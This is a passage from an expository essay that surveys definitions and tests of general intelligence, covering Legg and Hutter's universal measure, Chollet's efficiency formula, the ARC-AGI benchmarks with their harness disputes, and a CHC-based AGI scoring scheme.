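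Leike and Hutter built reference machines that give AIXI a bad prior, or set of starting assumptions. For any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, they can construct a prior that puts nearly all its weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome hell. As long as AIXI expects more than a very small reward from following the policy, it doesn't depart from it, so it never gets evidence that hell isn't there. Experience doesn't help, because an agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. In a game of predicting binary digits, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third digit right, while random guessing gets about half of them right.

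The scorer's weights can be just as bad. Suppose they put 99% of the total on an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first move leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and an agent that opens differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts it as close to the top score as one likes. (Their version of the measure covers slightly more environments and explicitly discounts later rewards.)

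These machines are contrived, but nobody has worked out what makes a reference machine sensible. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard one with a short translator. Somebody still has to choose the standard, and the rule gives little protection against bad machines. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines, which lets AIXI abandon a fixed policy only when its expected reward falls below about one in a thousand, needs just ten extra bits to imitate a good machine.

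Extra exploration can free AIXI from a bad prior, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but the score still depends just as much on the reference machine. Exploration can also be dangerous, since one such explorer has to try things that it expects to have extremely bad results. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The score is relative too, and means little until someone names the reference machine. Their proofs don't settle how much the ranking would vary among ordinary reference machines.

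### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, even after choosing a machine. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to check every shorter program. Some of these will still be running after a year, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A tester who finds a 40-bit program knows that the complexity is at most 40 bits, but may never learn whether a 35-bit program would also work. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable". Estimates can keep improving, but a tester never knows that they are right. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms.

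Legg and Hutter had sketched a way round this problem. A tester would generate random programs to serve as environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. The tester could replace the complexity measure with a computable one that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already used this substitute in the late 1990s for a test of letter sequences, the C-Test. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two series, one running forwards in steps of two and the other backwards, so the next letter is g. When people took the test, the results looked reasonable. Legg and Hutter mainly objected that the test-taker only watches and answers, whereas success in the world also depends on acting.

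Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive test in which a program generates environments and the agent has to adapt to each one. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any point. According to the summary of the anYnt project, which aimed to measure apes, people and machines on the same scale, the test should quickly estimate the agent's level and give a better estimate the longer it runs. It also has to suit agents that think at very different speeds. The problem of choosing a reference machine remains, because somebody has to decide which language the program uses to write its environments, and some kinds of environment will be shorter in that language than others. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) listed this test among many proposals and concluded that no empirical test of AGI was generally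 accepted.

A single total also doesn't show how an agent earned it. *From AGI to ASI* criticizes the universal score for this, and Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, address the same problem by splitting general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. Because any agent with limited resources has limited capability, they don't expect a general agent to succeed at everything, only at everything up to some level of difficulty.

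If a test has 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, an agent that solves all 50 tasks in the five easiest levels and no others gets the same total as one that solves five tasks at every level. But the first agent is completely general up to level five, while the second fails half of even the easiest tasks. Both the total and the generality can be measured without comparing an agent to others, which is an advantage over *g* when there is only one system to examine.

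The metric needs a measure of difficulty, and complexity doesn't work. Legg and Hutter point out that an extremely complicated environment is easy if it pays full reward whatever the agent does. They suggest calling a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. This fits intuition well, but a tester still has to find that solution, and for hard problems it may be as hard to find as the shortest program.

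### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Legg and Hutter's score doesn't account for how much computing power an agent uses. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed including it by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Optimisation here means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. An agent has more optimisation power when fewer of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it reaches. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the agent has in effect halved the range of possibilities ten times, which counts as 10 bits.

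"Cross-domain" means that the agent can do this in many parts of the world. Deep Blue can steer a chessboard and nothing else. A tiger is a dangerous fighter, but it can't defend itself against a person who leaves out poisoned meat. The word therefore refers mainly to breadth. The tiger example comes close to combining fields, because the person wins a contest of strength by using knowledge of poisons, but the definition doesn't require such combining. The panel of experts in separate rooms would count as a cross-domain optimiser if each expert were effective in their own field.

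Luke Muehlhauser restated the definition for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) calls intelligence "optimization power divided by resources used". Muehlhauser divides by resources because, if two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be acting more intelligently. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to call evolution stupid by human standards, despite the quality of its designs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up to his original post, he cited Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time.

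Legg and Hutter had already argued against this. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Division can also rank a less capable program higher. A program that achieves 10 bits of optimisation with one unit of energy scores 10, while one that achieves 40 bits with 100 units scores 0.4, although it can reach results far beyond the first one's. Division is suitable for comparing designs with similar results, as in Muehlhauser's example, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as important but separate, though their score does include one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs few observations to learn an environment will collect more of the reward there.

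Yet some correction for resources seems necessary in ordinary life. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin achieved his goals with an army and a secret police, and dividing by resources would account for these. The universal score avoids the problem differently, because every agent enters the same environments from the same starting point and brings no outside resources.

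Muehlhauser also suggested weighting environments by how much people care about them rather than by simplicity, so that science would count for more than abstract art, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. The score would then explicitly depend on human interests, which is a drawback if the aim is to compare all possible minds. But people can at least argue about whether science matters more than painting, while it is hard to see how they would argue about which of two abstract computers is the better reference machine.

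### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem weighted equally.

The same idea is easy to check for prediction, using the eight possible strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. A program sees the first two digits of a string and guesses the third. For each string it guesses right, there is another with the same first two digits that it guesses wrong. Every program therefore gets four of the eight strings right.

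The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds had raised this objection with Legg and Hutter, who replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't count all environments equally. Their reply works in the small case too. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up a quarter of the time, and each of the other six strings a twelfth of the time. A program that repeats the last digit is now right on 000, 111, 011 and 100, which is two thirds of the time, while one that always guesses the opposite is right only a third of the time.

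If all strings were equally likely, the past would be no guide to the future. A thousand sunrises in a row would be no evidence about the next morning, and no person or machine could learn anything. The actual world has regularities, such as objects that fall and seasons that return, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that does well on a great many of the problems that arise in it.

The objection is partly right. In a world where digits usually alternate, the program that repeats the last digit would do badly. Every learner relies on some assumption about which patterns are likely, and it will fail where that assumption is false. Leike and Hutter's bad priors are an extreme case. The theorem rules out an intelligence that would succeed in every conceivable world, but not one that can handle most of what this world contains.

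### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that even people lack general intelligence. He said in December 2025 that people feel general because they can handle every problem they can imagine, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Fast Company (2025), which reported the remark, also quoted him calling the concept "complete BS".

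Two months later, he and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and that people mistake these abilities for the full range of possible abilities. Their main example is chess, where ordinary programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player in history. They infer that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen looks good only in comparison with other people.

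The chess example shows that the best human performance at a task can be far below what is possible, but it is weaker evidence about the breadth of human ability. Carlsen can also drive, follow an argument and learn a new card game in an evening, and a chess program can't. Fast Company attributes roughly this objection to LeCun's opponents, who say that people still count as generalists compared with a calculator, even if they aren't the best at everything.

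Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. They are right about the fraction, because even 30 yes-or-no inputs have about a billion combinations. A rule can assign yes or no to each combination, so there are about 2 to the power of a billion possible rules. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorise about a billion answers. Failing at them is a limitation, but hardly evidence against a person's intelligence, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives such problems almost no weight. Unfamiliar problems with a learnable pattern are a more serious test, and nobody knows how many of them people would fail to solve.

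Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible" because an agent with a fixed amount of energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but one skill often serves many tasks, as arithmetic does in cooking, carpentry and accounting. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. The definition is feasible in theory. Leike and Hutter proved that a finite table of stored actions can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, because later rewards contribute so little. The objection is still fair in practice, since the table would be too large to build.

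Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", The Decoder reported. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the human brain and large AI models trained on broad data are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Although he defended the concept of general intelligence, he said a month later at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the AI of the time was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

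Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They add that it wouldn't matter if it were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. Their argument seems the stronger one, because what a system could do with unlimited resources is weak evidence of what it can do with the resources it has. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and with enough time and memory it could run any learning program that anyone might write, but nobody would call it generally intelligent straight out of the box.

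But Hassabis's distinction between general and universal is sound, even without the argument about Turing machines. Legg and Hutter's measure is universal because it covers every computable environment, and they never assumed that people would do well on it. A person could do badly on that measure and still be general in the sense of the 2021 metric if they succeeded at nearly every kind of task up to a moderate difficulty, and LeCun's examples don't show otherwise.

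Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is itself very broad. A system with this intelligence can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They expect such systems to consist of specialists, and argue that one AI should work out how proteins fold and a different one should fold laundry. But they accept that a single model can contain specialised parts and send each question to the right one, so the disagreement is largely about how to build a broad system. They don't define what counts as a useful task. They would measure a system by how fast it learns new skills, and they say the closest definition to their own is Chollet's, which also measures learning instead of performance.

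## General intelligence as efficient learning

Goldfeder and colleagues consider François Chollet's definition the closest to their own. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because it depends on both how well a system learns and how much help it had.

Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One grew up speaking Spanish and studied for a year. The other spoke only Korean and studied for three months. The second is probably the better learner, but the marks don't show it. Programmers can give a machine far more help than either student had. They can write good strategy into a chess program, or have it play millions of games against itself, and with enough of either it can reach almost any level of skill. But the program may still, like Deep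 Blue, be able to play only chess.

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far it must generalise from that experience.

### The formula

In simplified notation, the formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of *v* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *D* / (*P* + *E*), summed over curricula *C*

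A curriculum is one possible course of experience that brings the system to a pass mark on the task, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The value that the tester puts on reaching the pass mark is *v*. The fraction is the main part of the formula, and its three quantities all depend on program length, the measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter also used.

*P*, *E* and *D* are all measured against the shortest program that would pass the task. *P* is the share of that program that the system's priors already supply. *E* is the amount of relevant new information the system receives while learning, on the same scale. *D*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that the best solution to the training examples doesn't supply. *D* is near 0 when the test repeats the training and near 1 when the test is almost entirely different.

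Suppose systems A and B both pass a test of a new card game, and *D* is 0.6 for each. A had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. B had priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.6, so its fraction is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. They have the same skill, but A counts as more than three times as intelligent on this task.

Because MIRI's definition divides by resources, a weak program that uses few resources could outrank a strong one. Chollet's pass mark prevents the worst cases of this, since a system that can't reach it has no successful curriculum and scores zero on that task. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's can't be calculated exactly and depends on the reference machine. Chollet limited the range to tasks that people can do, because he wanted to compare machines with people, whereas Legg and Hutter tried to cover every computable environment.

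He turned the definition into a practical test by trying to control the quantities in the fraction. The tasks should need only priors that every person has, give the test-taker very little experience, and be new to both the system and its developers.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the largest shape might turn red while the others disappear. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

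The test stayed difficult for an unusually long time. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although models had improved greatly on other tests in between. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, took this as evidence that such models mostly retrieved and blended patterns from their training data.

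OpenAI's o3 is a model that reasons at length before it answers. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were private. Chollet said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

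ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles need longer chains of reasoning, and people spend about 300 seconds on each instead of 30. The best contest entry that year solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models soon scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

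### Training on look-alikes

These scores measure efficient learning only if the puzzles were new to the models, and the foundation suspects that many weren't. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the model has probably practised something close to most of the private test, even if none of the secret puzzles leaked.

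The foundation's evidence comes from its own test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the test's name. The model's training data clearly included ARC material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. The matches don't show how much of the model's score came from that training.

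In Chollet's formula, practice on tasks similar to those in the test increases experience and reduces generalisation difficulty, so the same score should count for less. But the benchmark's results include only the score, and outsiders can't adjust for experience they don't know about.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building systems that start with almost no knowledge. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles and their worked examples. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035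 each. Case and Danger supplied some core knowledge by hand, though anyone can read it. These scores are far below the commercial ones, but they bear more directly on Chollet's question because the systems' priors and experience are known. Vakde concludes that ARC is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The public can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its contest. It made these hidden games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

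One public game is called tu93 because a descriptive name might give away the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, which a player has to discover. A model receives a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should win. It then gets a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, along with the actions it may take. In every game, these actions are drawn from five keys, an undo command and a click on a cell. Nothing marks the walls, the exit or the piece the player controls.

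The player presses a key and compares the new grid with the old one. Cells that have shifted probably belong to the player's piece, and if nothing changes, a wall may be in the way. The player also has to guess the goal, because only winning a level reveals it. The first level is easy enough to win by luck. Later levels add the guards and then the patrols, while the earlier rules still apply. Nothing moves between turns, so the player can think for as long as necessary. Of 13 people who tried tu93, nine finished all nine levels.

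In one test, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run code. It began tu93 with a program for finding routes through the maze, added one for combat and another for the patrols, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against the grid.

Only actions that affect the game count towards the score, so a careless key press counts but a thousand lines of code do not. The foundation chose this rule to penalise systems that try everything until something works. A system of roughly that kind, a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture, won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games.

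### How the score works

For each level, the rule compares the number of actions the AI system took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%. An unfinished level scores zero. The foundation gives the maximum level score as 115%, although the formula as printed would allow 1.15², or about 132%.

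The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because early levels are easier. Suppose a game has five levels, as in the foundation's own example, and the baseline is 20 actions on each. A system takes 20, 20, 25 and 40 actions and fails the last level. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 39.5%

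A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, in this example 10/15 or 66.7%, so even very efficient play on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level, when it could earn at most 4% for that level.

The baseline comes from members of the public, usually about ten per game, who had never seen the game before. The foundation ranks the players who finished a level by how many actions they took and uses the median player, or, when the number of players is even, whichever of the middle two took more actions. At launch it used the second-best player and capped the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it changed both rules. On at least one level, an unlucky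 early choice made it impossible to match the lowest action count, and a player who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still score below 100% overall because of one bad level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. According to its figures for the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated from the logs of these attempts that the average tester would score 48%. The online critic momom2 called the contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. The criticism is fair about the human figure, since people who gave up on a level don't affect that level's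 baseline, but it is less convincing about the AI figure, because models that scored below 1% were also far below the average tester.

Momom2 also objected that the score hides superhuman play, because a system that needs half the baseline number of actions gets the same level score as one that needs a quarter. ARC Prize has since published a separate comparison without this limit, which counts the levels on which a model used fewer actions than the median person who finished them. A score of 99% on the original measure doesn't mean that the model beat the median person on 99% of levels.

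### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 soon stopped being hard for AI models. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter instead uses the developer's own system for preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
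|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the separate comparison with people, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from a run that used the provider adapter and scored 98.6%. Once a model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. The results surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

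Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In the game s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the parts of a mechanism and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a part by its colour. This reduced a picture of 4,096 cells to a few facts and the moves that would change them.

### The dispute over the harness

Before September, ARC Prize based its official scores only on a minimal set-up, to exclude harnesses in which human designers had done part of the thinking. It had good evidence for this concern. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35.

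OpenAI objected that the minimal set-up wasn't neutral either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past actions and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

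Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he replied that settings are fair if developers didn't build them for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and testers disclose the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The two columns in the table are easy to confuse. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compare, came from different harnesses. With the adapter and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result with the standard harness. But the model had also improved. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

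The adapter seems the fairer test for Chollet's question of how efficiently a system learns. It lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as a person would, and contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which is also useful for comparing companies on equal terms. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

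Harnesses designed around the games are different because, in Chollet's terms, their designers are adding priors. These can raise scores a lot. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the game so far and use it to plan. They reached about 99%, partly by rerunning low-scoring games with another model and keeping the better result. Their harness doesn't contain the rules of any game, and writing down a theory and testing it is useful far beyond ARC, so there is no sharp line between a general method and special preparation.

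### Open systems on limited hardware

The foundation's annual contest limits both cost and secrecy. Entrants must publish their systems, which run on hidden tasks with limited hardware and time and no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

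Frieder (2026) describes such a system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run within the contest limits, which for ARC-AGI-3 were one graphics processor and nine hours. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files so that they remain available when its working memory fills up. It is not trained on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many small design choices rather than any single one.

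These results make it hard to argue that a high score requires a huge budget. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence than the commercial results, because the designers built their systems for this contest, a kind of preparation that the foundation tries to keep off its official leaderboard. The foundation meant the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. If so, low scores partly reflect the difficulty of seeing shapes in a table of numbers, which human players never had to do.

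### Cost and the limits of closed games

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra was therefore expensive to run, even though it was efficient in its actions. Chollet's formula doesn't count computing costs, but ARC Prize lists them beside its scores because it regards cost as part of efficiency. The cost gap may not last. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 had already reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 per puzzle. People had received $5 per puzzle on top of a fee for turning up.

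A more basic limitation is that the action count covers only the experience a player gains during the game, while Chollet's formula also includes earlier experience. A person has spent years seeing and handling objects before the test, and a model has been trained on a vast amount of text and perhaps a great many practice games. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn a new game from very few moves. It can't show how much earlier training this required, so it doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person overall.

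The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. In contrast, someone starting a business or a research project may have to choose the goal, and the same action may not work twice. The games do require players to combine rules from earlier levels, but they exclude language and outside knowledge by design. None of them requires combining fields the way exposing the forged letter required both chemistry and history, so a perfect score is not evidence that a system can do this.

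Narrow tests can still indicate broader abilities. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees the same skills of finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring in recent mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has shown that scores on these games predict success in mathematics.

### A target that moves

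As AI systems caught up, ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 then replaced ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder describes this as typical of benchmarks, with companies working towards a target score until they reach it. A sceptic might add that a test of general intelligence means little if its designers replace it whenever a machine passes.

ARC Prize replies that the definition has stayed the same. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because each benchmark samples only some of those skills, a system that fails one falls short of AGI, but a system that passes may still lack others. That reasoning is sound, but it needs a criterion for when AGI has been reached, or no result could ever be enough. Chollet offered one in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and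 hard for AI.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not claim that it was AGI. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not just the discovery of rules hidden by a designer. ARC Prize is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Ordinary people can't build AI systems, and many would struggle to invent something new on demand. Unless the tasks remain easy for them, ARC-AGI-4 will measure something other than the gap that Chollet's stopping point describes.

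## General intelligence as matching the full range of human abilities

ARC's games exclude language and acquired knowledge so that the score reflects learning. A broader definition starts from everything a human mind can do. Researchers list the abilities, test a machine on each one and compare the results with people's. They have to decide which abilities belong on the list, which people to compare with, and whether strengths can make up for gaps. Depending on these decisions, the same set of results can give a total of 57% or zero.

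### Ten abilities at 10% each

The best-known scheme comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, in which psychologists arrange human abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top and broad abilities below it. Each of the ten abilities on the list counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

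Each ability has smaller parts with their own points. Under reasoning, four of the ten points are for induction, finding the rule behind some examples. Deduction earns two points, and so does theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know. In one theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and carries it to the till. The crisps are mouldy, and the test-taker has to say whether she is likely to know. The last two points are for planning and adaptation. One planning task is to fit three cities into a 14-day trip when only some of them have direct flights. In the adaptation task, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right.

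Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The test-taker might read four words and list the three nonsense ones in alphabetical order, or say whether two short tunes were the same. Other questions are about the layout of a kitchen or the plot of a whole film.

Long-term memory storage covers what a system retains from recent experience. A user might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, last week's grocery list, or a balance sheet in the format the user and the system agreed on a few days earlier. These tasks are easy for most people, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them.

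| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

(Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 a total of 58%, with five points for working memory, but its scores on the parts of that test add up to four.)

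GPT-5's results are an example of a jagged profile. It got full marks for mathematics but could not remember a conversation from the previous day. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from speed or from storing or retrieving long-term memories.

These scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues listed only the same two models on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) was still using their figures in November. Some of the gaps have probably closed since. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, but 2026 models have mastered ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to discover unstated rules from feedback. The mathematics score can't rise, because GPT-5 already has the maximum of ten points, and a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score.

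Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the total to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI, and expected the rest to need mostly ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, also a co-author of the definition, put the chance that some system would score at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He may be right about the dates, but the remaining points could take more work than those already scored. The points that GPT-5 lacked included all ten for memory storage, where two years of progress had produced no gain.

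The scheme lists tasks rather than fixed questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues invite people to grade systems themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. It also makes the scheme less of an operational definition, because two careful graders may give the same system different totals.

### How a strength can hide a weakness

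Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the ten abilities depend on each other. Advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and following a film needs hearing, vision and working memory. Many of their tests therefore use several abilities at once, but they don't require combining fields. The sample general knowledge questions about chemistry, history and economics come under separate headings, so the panel of experts in closed rooms could get full marks.

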